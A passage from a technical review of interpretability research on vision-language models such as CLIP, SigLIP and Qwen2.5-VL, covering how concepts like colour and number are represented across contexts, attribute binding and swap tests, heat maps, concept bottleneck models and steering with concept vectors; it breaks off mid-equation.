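CLIP and SigLIP represent "three" in partly the same way across regimes, but most of each direction is specific to one regime. CLIP's consistency averages 0.19 across regimes and 0.66 within them. Because individual pairs vary, even two regimes with identical average directions would score only about 0.66. Dividing each transfer score by the score within the target regime gives a rough cosine between the average directions, about 0.3 for CLIP and 0.4 for SigLIP. By the study's measure, CLIP shows no fragmentation because all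 12 transfers beat chance, but transfers can beat chance even when the directions mostly differ.

The strongest transfers in the table are between dots and spheres, which look alike. Part of their common direction may encode filled area instead of number. In DINOv3, digits shared no detectable direction with any other regime. Captions may help CLIP and SigLIP connect digits to the other regimes, because people use "three" for both a digit and a group of objects. But the encoders also differ in their training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

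Other concepts transferred better. The change from dog to horse beat the baseline in 99.3% of transfers between styles such as photographs and sketches, and the change from young to old did so in 94.6%. The figure was 51.8% for clean to dirty and 18.3% for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions transfer when the visual cue stays the same, as a horse's outline does in a sketch. They did not test hue, but a red square and a red circle share a visible cue, so "red" may well transfer better than "three".

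They also used each direction as a probe in the other regimes, after estimating the new regime's average from five images of each number. This estimate corrects the probe's threshold, so the test measures only the direction. Encoders with more consistent directions across regimes had more accurate transferred probes (rank correlation 0.77). Encoders with stronger directions within regimes also tended to have stronger ones across them (0.68).

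### How a prompt changes the representation of an image

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, varied the context by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B the same images after different prompts. The prompt had to come first because each token in these language models can draw only on the tokens before it, so a prompt that follows the image cannot change the visual tokens.

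The images contained coloured shapes, each covering a 4 × 4 block of visual tokens. Song and colleagues computed a concept vector for "red" by averaging the activations of all red objects in 1,000 images, without a prompt, and subtracting the average for all objects. The projection, which is the dot product of an object's activations with this vector, measures how strongly the activations encode red. They compared three prompts: "Focus on the shape of each object in the image", the same sentence with "color" in place of "shape", and a plain description of the objects.

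Compared with the description prompt, the shape prompt increased a red square's projection onto "square" much more than its projection onto "red", while the colour prompt mainly increased the projection onto "red". The effect was selective, since projections onto colours and shapes absent from the image changed comparatively little. Prompts could also strengthen properties they did not mention. For example, asking for a description of only the shape in front also strengthened the representation of that object's colour.

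A further analysis suggests that the change is a matter of degree. Song and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL on 36 images, one for each combination of six colours and six shapes, and measured how similar the activations were for every pair. Under both prompts, shared shape explained the similarities better than shared colour, but its advantage was smaller under the colour prompt.

The results of Song and colleagues suggest how a probe trained under one prompt could fail under another, though they did not test this. As a hypothetical example, suppose red objects have a projection of 3 onto the "red" direction after a colour prompt, and other objects have 0. A red-or-not probe would put its boundary at 1.5. If the projection of red objects is only 1.2 after a shape prompt, the probe misses all of them, even though the direction has not changed. A probe that picks the highest of six colour scores would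 be safer, provided the scores shrink together.

The direction of "red" could also change with the prompt. Projections onto fixed vectors would not detect that change, but the transfer test would if the tester used the same images with two different prompts as the contexts. Until someone runs that test, a probing result from a VLM's language model applies only to the prompt used, so the tester should report the prompt and whether it came before or after the image. Probes on a vision encoder that never receives the prompt avoid this problem.

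### From pictures to words

Going from a picture of something red to the word "red" is a larger change of context. Their representations could occupy different regions even in the shared space of a contrastive model. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to study this in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2.

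A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each vector a as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

Each d is a learned direction, or feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. Here the network had 4,096 features and set all but the strongest activations to 0. Training adjusts the features, without concept labels, until the sums closely reproduce the original vectors. People then work out what a feature stands for from the images or captions that activate it.

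Papadimitriou and colleagues trained the autoencoders on 600,000 vectors from photographs and their captions. Five runs on SigLIP2 with different random starting points produced quite different sets of features, and the average cosine similarity between matched features was only 0.16. But the 512 most active features accounted for about 99% of all activation, and their average was 0.92. These features mostly represented common concepts such as "red", while those for rare concepts such as "yaks" changed from run to run.

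To see whether a feature served both images and text, they computed its modality score:

modality score = mean activation on images / (mean activation on images + mean activation on text)

A feature that responds equally to images and text scores 0.5. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, which means they responded mainly to one or the other, and this pattern was even stronger among the most active features. So an autoencoder is likely to have one feature for red things in pictures and a separate one for the word "red" in captions.

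These features can still work together. The bridge score for an image feature i and a text feature j is the average of z_i × z_j over matching images and captions, multiplied by the cosine between the two features' directions. The score is high when the features respond to matching inputs and point in similar directions. In CLIP, the text feature for "banana" had high bridge scores with image features for bananas on a table or in someone's hand.

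The bridge scores of all feature pairs sum to the average dot product between the reconstructed vectors of matching images and captions, so each score is that pair's contribution to the average. But a pair would get a high score if one feature responded to almost every image and the other to almost every caption, even though such a pair doesn't help the model tell a right caption from a wrong one.

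Some features responded only to images or only to text, even though their directions barely distinguished the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's cut-off, which removes low scores. For example, if a feature's raw score is 0.9 for a picture of a red square and 0.7 for its caption, and the autoencoder keeps only scores above 0.8, the feature responds only to the picture. It then gets a modality score of 1, although the raw scores were close. The modality score can therefore exaggerate how separate the two representations are.

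#### Making a picture from a word

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about a generative VLM, Gemma 3 4B. They took the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Starting from a plain grey image, they then adjusted the pixels until the image's activations at that layer, minus those for plain grey, pointed in a similar direction to the word's. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. If a separate model recognises Jupiter, the word's activations must have contained some information about the planet's appearance.

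The test covered more than 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. GPT-5 received the category as a hint, as in "What animal is in the image?" At layer 1, it recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70% of the seasons. With only four seasons, a guess would be right about a quarter of the time. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals, at about 45%.

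Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20. InternVL3-8B showed no such drop for animals, the only category tested on it, so the drop may be specific to Gemma. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed a recognisable image that exists. Some successes have a different explanation, because many of the images contained written words instead of a picture of the concept. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these images. They tested no colours or simple geometric shapes, so the result doesn't show that "red" or "square" aligns at layer 1.

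#### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies mostly measure different things. Papadimitriou and colleagues asked which features an autoencoder uses for ordinary photographs and captions. Wybitul and colleagues asked whether any image exists that matches a word's activations. Such an image could exist even if most photographs of the concept don't match those activations. Wybitul and colleagues also removed the average difference between images and text before comparing them, which can change the result completely.

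Suppose the first of two activations separates images from words and the second encodes colour:

| Input | Original vector | After subtracting the average for its type |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of something red | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Picture of something green | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| The word "red" | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| The word "green" | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |

The red picture and the word "red" have a cosine of −0.92 before the subtraction and 1 after it. An autoencoder trained on the original vectors could reasonably use separate features for pictures and words, while the method of Wybitul and colleagues would find perfect alignment. Both descriptions of the model would be correct. Matching would also work, since the red picture is still closer to "red" than to "green".

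*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) supports this account. Taking the difference between two samples cancels any constant offset, and agreement between separate image and text models was higher for these differences (0.31 on average) than for individual samples (0.19).

Other mismatches remain after such a correction. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two street scenes whose images have a cosine similarity of 0.96 but whose captions have a similarity of only 0.44. Over a large set of photographs, an image model and a text model disagreed roughly three times as much as two text models did about which scenes were similar. CLIP's two encoders disagreed only slightly less. Gideoni and colleagues argue that the mismatch comes from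 the data, because a picture and its caption contain different information. If so, no single linear map will translate every concept from images to text, though one may still work for some concepts, such as "red".

The studies also examined different kinds of model and different stages of processing. A direct comparison would train a probe for "red" on pictures and test it on colour words, at the same layer of one model, with and without subtracting the averages.

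### Whether context dependence is a defect

A representation that changes with context may help the model. When someone asks about colour, strengthening colour relative to shape should make the right answer easier to pick out. Song and colleagues tested this by freezing an object's visual tokens from a chosen layer onwards, so that the prompt could no longer change them. Whichever layer they chose, the model's score for the right colour fell relative to its score for another object's colour. This suggests that the changes were useful, but freezing stops all later processing of those tokens, not just the prompt's influence, and the model may still answer correctly when the gap between the two scores shrinks.

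Separate directions for three dots and three fingers have no such obvious benefit. The model might have to learn the same things about "three" again in each new context. Gideoni and colleagues found a failure of this kind between pictures and words. A VLM did not recognise a concept that was missing from its paired training data, even when its vision and language models had both learned it.

A probe can transfer poorly between two contexts even when they share a component that the model can use. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a probe for left and right was only 60% accurate when applied to above and below in Qwen2-VL-2B. Yet amplifying the probe's direction corrected a third of the model's errors about vertical position.

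To tell whether a context-dependent change is a useful adaptation or a defect, a tester could undo only that change. After a colour prompt, the tester would reset each object's projection onto the "red" direction to its value without a prompt. If the model then names colours less accurately, and an equal change in a random direction doesn't reduce accuracy, the adaptation was useful. For number, the tester could fine-tune several VLMs to count dots and then test them on counting fingers. If the improvement carries over only in models whose directions for dots and fingers are similar, fragmentation is a defect. If it carries over equally well in the other models, the separate directions do little harm.

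## Separating concepts and attaching them to the right object

A model that encodes red the same way for squares and circles may still fail to encode which object is red. Explaining its answers about a picture with two objects also requires separation and binding. Separation means that one property can change in the representation without disturbing another. For example, if someone repaints a red square green, the activations that encode its shape should stay the same. Binding means that the representation records which properties belong to the same object, and a model can have separation without it.

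### How adding vectors loses the pairing

Suppose a model represents an object by adding three vectors:

z(red square) = m + c_red + s_square

Here m is the average over all objects, c_red is the part that red objects have in common, and s_square is the part that squares have in common. Colour and shape are separate by construction, because repainting the square changes only the colour part.

Now suppose the vector for a whole picture is the sum of its objects' vectors. A red square and a blue circle give

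(m + c_red + s_square) + (m + c_blue + s_circle) = 2m + c_red + c_blue + s_square + s_circle

and a blue square and a red circle give

(m + c_blue + s_square) + (m + c_red + s_circle) = 2m + c_red + c_blue + s_square + s_circle

The two vectors are identical, so no classifier could use them to tell the pictures apart. Scaling the vectors to the same length doesn't change this. They would also stay identical if we added a term for each object's position, because "left" and "right" would each appear once in both sums.

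To distinguish the pictures, a model must break one of the two assumptions. It can add a term to each object's vector that depends on the combination, such as b_red,square, so that the vector is more than the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Or it can avoid adding the objects' vectors together, for example by keeping them separate. A generative VLM can do this because its language model receives many visual tokens, while CLIP has only one vector for the whole image.

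### Swapped pairs and held-out combinations

The swap test checks binding. The tester shows the model a picture of a red square and a blue circle and offers two captions, "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle". Both captions contain the same words, so a model can only beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing if it uses the pairing of colors with shapes.

The tester should also offer the same captions with a picture of the swapped objects. A model that always prefers the first caption, perhaps because red squares are more common in its training data, will be right for one picture and wrong for the other. Giving credit only when both answers are correct lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The tester can make the swapped picture by exchanging the colours and leaving the shapes in place, or the reverse. If the set includes both kinds, neither "red on the left"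 nor "square on the left" predicts the right caption.

The held-out combination test checks whether a VLM encodes colour separately from shape. The tester trains a colour probe on every colour-shape combination except red squares, then tries it on red squares. If the probe classifies them as red, the encoding of red carries over to a shape that never appeared with it in the probe's training. The VLM's own training data almost certainly included red squares, so the test examines how the encoding is organised rather than whether the model can handle something entirely new.

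A model can pass either test and fail the other. The table shows what would happen in three imaginary models that all add their objects' vectors together.

| An object's vector consists of | Held-out combination test | Swap test |
|---|---|---|
| A colour part and a shape part | Pass | Fail |
| An unrelated vector for every combination | Fail | Pass |
| A colour part, a shape part and a small part for the combination | Pass | Pass |

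### CLIP as a bag of words

Researchers call a model a bag of words if it treats a caption or picture as an unordered collection of concepts. CLIP often behaves this way in swap tests. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tests whether this happens because CLIP's vectors lack information about which concepts belong to which object, or because the comparison between image and text fails to use that information.

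The researchers used three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects each. CLEVR shows simple shapes, and PUG:SPAR shows animals. In PUG:SPAR, the animal on the left is always blue or made of grass and the one on the right is always red or made of stone, so a model can infer part of the answer from position. They built a third set, PUG:SPARE, without this shortcut.

Each kind of object had two linear probes, one trained on CLIP's image vectors and the other on its text vectors. The cube probes, for example, were trained to predict the colour of the cube in a scene that also contained a cylinder. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the results of repeating the swap test after a remedy that changes only how CLIP compares the vectors.

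| Scenes | Swap test | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | Swap test after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |

CLIP's accuracy in choosing between captions was close to chance, yet the probes almost always identified the right colour. CLIP's image and text vectors therefore both change when the objects swap colours, which rules out the purely additive model for these scenes.

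Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with random guessing among eight attributes, which is right about 12% of the time. That baseline is too low for a test of binding, because a probe that could identify the two colours in a scene, but not which object had which, would be right 50% of the time. The researchers also trained control encoders to detect which attributes were present without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders still scored 66% for images and 85% for text. So part of a high score can come from pairing information that an encoder retains without being trained to. CLIP's 96% for images is 30 points above the control, but its 100% for text is only 15 points above.

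The probes also faced an easier task than a full test on held-out combinations. The paper reports that each "attribute-object binding pair" occurs in only one part of the data. The term presumably refers to the pairing in a whole scene, such as a red cube with a blue cylinder, because a cube probe trained without red cubes could not learn to answer "red". The researchers also say they focus on binding rather than on generalising to new combinations.

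As the number of objects in the scene increased, accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% to about 60%, while accuracy on text vectors stayed above 80%. Words for different objects are in separate tokens, which may make them easier to keep apart than objects that overlap in a picture.

Another experiment used a visual search task, in which a classifier had to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. Koishigarina and colleagues take this as further evidence of binding, but an additive model could also pass. The number of red objects equals the number of cubes unless the red sphere is present, which makes it one higher. A classifier could therefore detect the red sphere by comparing the two totals, without information about which object was red. This strategy would fail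 on the swap test and the probes on two-object scenes, because the totals are the same in both pictures.

#### A linear remedy

If both encoders record the pairing but in different ways, translating one into the other should help. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix A, which multiplies the text vector t before the comparison with the image vector v:

score = v · (At)

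Training followed CLIP's own method, except that every batch also included captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. The matrix has about 590,000 trainable parameters, while retraining the whole model adjusts 428 million. Training the matrix raised accuracy on the swap test to between 94% and 97%, and retraining the whole model raised it to 100%.

The probes suggest that this works because it aligns the directions that encode the pairing in images and in text. The cosines between these directions were only 0.09 to 0.20 before the change and 0.65 to 0.78 afterwards. CLIP's original training does little to align them, since a batch of ordinary captions rarely contains one that differs from the right caption only in its pairing.

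The fix helped less with photographs. A matrix trained on COCO photographs raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on the attribute questions in ARO, a benchmark in which the model chooses between two captions. It raised accuracy from 62% to 74% on the swapped captions in the SugarCrepe benchmark, while a matrix trained on a different collection raised it to 68%. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects. Poor alignment therefore explains nearly all of CLIP's failure on the simple scenes, but it may be only one of several causes in photographs.

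### Whether geometry rules out binding

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic. They argue that a model cannot both represent basic image content correctly and bind attributes to the right objects if it gives every image and text one vector of length 1 and compares these vectors by cosine similarity. They make similar arguments about spatial relations and negation, and conclude that neither retraining the encoders nor applying a new projection to the vectors can solve the problem.

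Their argument about binding has three steps:

1. A picture of a car and a ball should match "car" and "ball" better than it matches any other object. The vector that is most similar to both objects and least similar to all the others is the sum of the car vector and the ball vector, scaled to length 1.
2. A red car should still be closer to a black car than to a ball, so colour can move the car's vector only slightly. The colour should also bring the vector closer to the text "red". Kang and colleagues assume that it moves the vector exactly in the direction of the text vector for "red", and by the same amount for cars and balls.
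3. The red car and black ball then have the same total as the black car and red ball, so the two pictures get the same vector.

The last step, the swap derivation from the additive model, is correct if the first two steps hold. Kang and colleagues call the assumption in step 2 strong, but argue that adding random noise to it does not change the result. However, a part that depends systematically on the combination is not random noise, and a model needs such a part to bind concepts to the right objects.

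Step 1 is also stricter than the content requirement. A picture of a car and a ball has to match "car" better than "tree", but its score for "car" doesn't have to be as high as geometry allows. Many vectors near the sum meet the requirement and can also encode information about the pairing.

A small example shows how much room there is. Give every vector one entry each for red, blue, square and circle, and two more entries that can record the pairing. Suppose the image encoder uses one of these and the text encoder uses the other:

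| Input | Red, blue, square, circle | Image pairing entry | Text pairing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a red square and a blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Picture of a blue square and a red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| "A red square and a blue circle" | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "A blue square and a red circle" | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.2 |

The first picture has a cosine of 0.990 with both captions, so this model can only guess in the swap test. But a probe can read the pairing perfectly from either the pictures or the captions alone. A matrix that moves the text encoder's pairing entry into the column that the image encoder uses raises the cosine with the right caption to 1.000 and lowers the other to 0.980. After CLIP multiplies the cosines by 100, the right caption gets 88% of the probability. The content is still intact, since the picture matches "square" far better than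 it matches a shape that isn't there.

Both studies explain why CLIP fails the swap test, but they disagree about whether a new projection can help. The claim that none can requires the swapped pictures to have identical vectors, and Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors differ enough for one matrix to reach 95%. The impossibility argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. Because a sum is the best vector for content alone, a model trained mainly to match content may keep only a small trace of the pairing.

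#### How close CLIP's vectors are to sums

Measurements of CLIP fit this weaker claim. According to *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), sums of object vectors account for 90–92% of the variation in CLIP's text vectors for whole scenes, and for 75–84% of the variation in its image vectors on PUG:SPARE. Such a sum still contains the pairing of color and shape as long as the vector for "red square" is not just the vector for "red" plus the vector for "square".

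Text vectors are especially close to sums. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compared phrase vectors with the sums of their parts and found that the text encoders of VLMs were nearly as additive as Word2Vec, an early method that assigns each word a fixed vector. The average cosine was 0.99 for Word2Vec and 0.79 for the language model BERT. But a cosine near 1 does not show that the pairing is missing. In the example above, each vector has a cosine of 0.995 with the plain sum of its concepts, and the pairing can still be read from it perfectly.

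Averaging the vectors of separately encoded objects can make image retrieval worse. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) encoded each object in a scene separately, with phrases such as "large red rubber sphere", and averaged the vectors into a single query. The right image appeared among the top ten results 9.4% of the time, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary CLIP baseline, although the separate vectors worked almost perfectly for finding individual attributes.

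Relations such as "left of" seem to affect CLIP's text representation even less than colours do. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) edited captions and compared their representations before and after. The average cosine similarity was 0.943 when the edit changed a colour and 0.992 when it changed a relation.

#### Keeping the parts separate

Kang and colleagues propose a remedy that represents a scene with many vectors instead of one. They keep CLIP's vectors for all image patches and all words, compute the cosine similarity between every patch and every word, and train a small network to score the resulting grid. On a two-way colour test built from the Natural Colors Dataset, this raised accuracy from 63% to 96%. On CLEVR-bind, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 20% to 40%, which is still low.

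Keeping the vectors separate makes binding possible but does not guarantee it. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) reports that when words are matched to image patches, the word "red" in the caption "A yellow cylinder and a red cube" can attach to the cylinder. Each word's vector already contains information from the other words in the caption, so the mix-up can happen before any comparison with the image.

NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers retrained with shuffled captions of photographs, scored 22% on CLEVR-bind, no better than the original CLIP. Training on swapped captions for one kind of scene evidently does not teach binding in general. A useful next experiment would be to combine both tests in this section by training the matrix A without any red squares and then running the swap test on red squares.

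### What recognising new combinations requires

The additive model does badly at binding, but there is a good reason for a network to come close to it. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a model's vectors must look like if probes trained on some combinations are to work on all the others. They set three requirements:

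- **Divisibility**: the vector space has room for every combination, so that a set of probes could in principle output any of them.
- **Transferability**: probes trained on any permitted subset of combinations classify all combinations correctly.
- **Stability**: probes trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to the same image.

Their theorem covers concepts with two values each, such as red or green and square or circle. It assumes a fixed encoder and linear probes trained by gradient descent on a standard loss. With k concepts, one rule permits every training subset that contains just over half of the combinations. The other permits small subsets made up of a starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in one concept. With two concepts, both rules mean training on three of the four combinations and testing on the fourth, as in the held-out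 test.

Under these conditions, the vector for each combination must be a sum of one part per concept. The step from green to red must also be at right angles to the step from circle to square. Conversely, vectors with this structure meet all three requirements.

Sums help because they make the step from green to red the same for squares as for circles. The need for right angles is easier to see with an example. Suppose a green circle is at (0, 0), a red circle is at (2, 0), and turning a circle into a square adds (0, 1). The green square is then at (0, 1) and the red square at (2, 1). A colour probe trained on every object except the green square puts its boundary where the first number is 1, halfway between the green circle and the nearest red object, so it classifies the green square correctly.

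Suppose instead that turning a circle into a square adds (1.5, 1), so the green square is at (1.5, 1) and the red square is at (3.5, 1). The probe trained without the green square has the same boundary as before, because gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin, and it therefore classifies the green square as red. A slanted boundary would classify all four objects correctly, but training on the other three doesn't produce one. The error occurs even though the vectors are still exact sums, because changing the shape also moves the object in the colour direction.

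Unlike the disentanglement score, this condition concerns directions, so it does not require each number in the vector to stand for one property. The vector must have at least k dimensions, regardless of how many values each concept has.

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely versions of CLIP, SigLIP and the image-only model DINO fit this structure. They estimated the part of the vector for each value by averaging the vectors of all images with that value, such as all red ones. They then checked how well sums of these parts reproduced the image vectors, considering only the directions that the concept probes used. The sums explained 40–60% of the variation, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights.

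They also trained probes on 10% of all combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. Models whose vectors were closer to sums had more accurate probes on all three datasets. This supports the theory, although encoders that are better overall could score higher on both measures for some other reason.

The theorem does not imply that a good model must fail at binding. It describes each image by a single list of concept values, and Uselis and colleagues point out that such a list cannot represent which attribute belongs to which object. But if every object's vector were an exact sum of concept vectors, and a picture's vector were the sum of its objects' vectors, the model would fail every swap test. The sum has to be exact mostly because of the theorem's strict stability requirement. If a model only has to give right answers, not identical probabilities, its vectors can include a small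 extra component for each combination of concepts. The measured 40–60% leaves a remainder large enough to contain such a component, though some of that remainder may be unrelated to binding.

### Whether the evidence is on the right object

Heat maps, unlike probes and swap tests, are meant to show which parts of a picture a score depends on. They colour each region according to its contribution to the score. If a picture contains a red square and a blue circle, and the model binds correctly, the heat map for the text "red square" should highlight the square and not the circle.

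Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, developed a heat map for CLIP. In the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, one summary token gathers information from all the patches, and its vector becomes the image vector. The method gives patch i the value

H_i = max(0, λ_i × (w₁v_i1 + w₂v_i2 + … + w_C v_iC))

The v's are the C numbers that patch i can pass to the summary token. Each w is a gradient, which measures how much the match between image and text would rise if the corresponding number increased slightly at the summary token. The factor λ_i, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the summary token attends to the patch. The maximum removes patches that lower the score.

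The maps pick out regions that matter to CLIP. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the pixels with the highest values in the maps, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell faster than with any other method they compared. The maps also helped 34 people predict which of two captions CLIP would prefer, raising their accuracy from 68% to 80%.

#### Colour, shape and position

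To compare attributes, Zhao and colleagues took 50 CLEVR images and outlined the objects that each word described, such as all the red ones. They checked CLIP's heat map for each word against these outlines.

| Attribute | Cosine similarity with the correct objects | Correlation with the correct objects |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.67 | 0.042 |
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| Material | 0.58 | 0.015 |
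| Size | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| Location | 0.28 | 0.011 |

Colour scored highest on both measures, and size and location scored lowest. In a further test, adding "left" to "sphere" did not change the map's similarity to the correct object. This fits the weak effect of relation words on CLIP's text vectors.

The cosines may overstate the maps' accuracy. Even a uniform map has a cosine of 0.5 with objects that cover a quarter of the image. The correlations, which correct for this, are all close to zero. The cosines and correlations are also hard to reconcile. A cosine of 0.67 with such a low correlation would normally require the red objects to fill about 40% of the image, but objects in CLEVR scenes are much smaller. The ranking of the attributes is therefore more reliable than either set of values.

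#### Phrases

A phrase such as "red square" tests binding more directly than a single word. For 60 photographs, Zhao and colleagues compared the heat map for an adjective-noun phrase with the sum of the maps for its two words. When both words fitted the picture, the average cosine similarity was 0.975. It was 0.787 when they instead multiplied the word maps, which would keep only regions that fit both words. In a picture with no white horse, CLIP's map for "white horse" highlighted the horses that were there, and scores for such mismatched phrases were close to the score for the noun alone.

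Zhao and colleagues see this additivity as a possible source of CLIP's ability to handle new situations. The additive model predicts this additivity, and both have the same drawback. For the phrase "red square" and a picture of a blue square and a red circle, adding the word maps would highlight both objects, although neither is a red square.

### False detections in concept bottleneck models

Misplaced evidence matters most when people use a VLM's concept scores to explain a prediction. A concept bottleneck model predicts an image's category from the image's concept scores alone, as the classifiers of Yun and colleagues did, and many such models take these scores from CLIP. The explanation "this is a fox because it has a tail and paws" is accurate only if a high score for "tail" means that the image shows a tail.

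Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this with parts of animals, everyday objects and buildings. For each part, they compared three groups of images: a category that normally has the part, with the part visible; the same category, with the part not visible; and a category that never has the part. The table gives CLIP's average score for the part's name.

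| Dataset | Part visible | Same category, part not visible | Category without the part | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which images where the part wasn't visible scored higher than images where it was, so 50% is no better than chance. CLIP's scores depended on whether the category usually has the part, and hardly at all on whether the picture showed it.

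Part of the effect may come from the images. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that pictures with a missing part are more often close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores. The test covered parts, not colours or shapes. False detections of colour are probably rarer for plain shapes, because a square is far less likely to be red than a fox is to have a tail. They could be common for objects with a typical colour, such as strawberries or fire engines.

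One attempted correction splits the scores into an object part and a context part. It gives more weight to the components of CLIP's encoder whose heat maps overlap with the true location of the concept. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this improved the detection of visible parts from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. Most false detections remained, and the accuracy of the bottleneck models fell by less than one percentage point.

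### Why a plausible heat map does not prove binding

On ImageNet, Kazmierczak and colleagues used CLIP's uncorrected heat maps to outline parts that were in the picture, and the maps classified 71% of pixels correctly. But the score from summing the same kind of map did not indicate whether a part was visible. Someone who looked only at pictures with a visible tail would see the map highlight roughly the right area and might conclude that CLIP detects tails.

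A map can also look like binding when the score contains none. Suppose a model scores "red square" by giving each object one point for being red and one for being square:

| Picture | Points for each object | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 4 |
| Two blue squares, two red circles | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

The two pictures get the same score, although only the first contains a red square. The brightest spot in the first picture is on that square, as it would be if the model bound colour to shape. A person looking at the map sees that both highlights fall on one object, but the model's total does not include that information.

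Li, Ma and Peng (2024), in *DEAL*, point out that a map highlighting the correct object does not show whether the model used the object's texture or its colour. They also found that CLIP's maps for different features of a dog, such as "floppy ears" and "white chest", often covered the same region or fell on the background.

Heat maps are more informative when combined with a swap test. When a tester swaps the colours of the square and circle, the map for "red square" should lose its bright spot, and the score should fall more than it does after an equally large change that keeps each shape's colour. If the map changes but the score does not, as in the table above, the model's answer does not depend on the pairing of colour and shape that the map appears to show.

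## Whether the answer depends on the image and the encoded concept

One way to test causal use is to swap the colours in a picture and check whether the score changes. A tester can also alter the activations that encode "red" without changing the picture, which tests whether the model uses that encoding. Recolouring a strawberry blue tests whether the answer comes from the image or from a prior, an expectation learned in training.

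### Steering with a concept vector

The simplest concept vector is a difference of means. To turn green objects red, the tester runs pictures of red objects and matching pictures of green ones through the model, records the activations h at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean of h for red objects − mean of h for green objects

If the two sets contain the same shapes, sizes and positions, those properties contribute equally to both averages and cancel out. Steering then adds the vector with a chosen strength α:

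h′ = h + αv

The later layers continue from h′ instead of h. At α = 1, the average green activation moves exactly onto the average red one.

Suppose the picture shows a green square and a blue circle, and the tester uses a vector for "red" to steer only the patches that cover the square. The model should now answer "red" when asked for the square's colour, while its answers about the square's shape, the circle's colour and both shapes' positions should stay the same. The tester asks these other questions because the vector might simply make the word "red" more likely, in which case the model would probably call the circle red too.

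A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so the tester also needs a control with random vectors. Each random vector r gets the same length as the real change:

r′ = r × ‖αv‖ / ‖r‖

The tester adds r′ in place of αv, repeats this with many random vectors, and compares how often the answer becomes "red". If the concept vector succeeds 80% of the time and the random ones 2%, the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its length. But this is a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions the later layers use, so it may have hardly any effect. A stricter control adds the vector for another concept, such as size, scaled to the same length.

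### Exchanging one colour for another

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They changed the visual tokens at the connector's output, before the language model processed them. To compute their mean-based vector for a colour, they took the average activation for drawn shapes of that colour, subtracted the average over all activations, and scaled the result to length 1.

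They compared these vectors with vectors from linear probes. Each probe learned a single direction, used it to weight the tokens, and predicted from their weighted average whether the colour was in the picture. The learned direction, scaled to length 1, is the probe-based vector.

Instead of choosing a strength, the researchers exchanged a source concept A for a target concept B in every visual token:

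h′ = h − (h · v_A)v_A + (h · v_A)v_B

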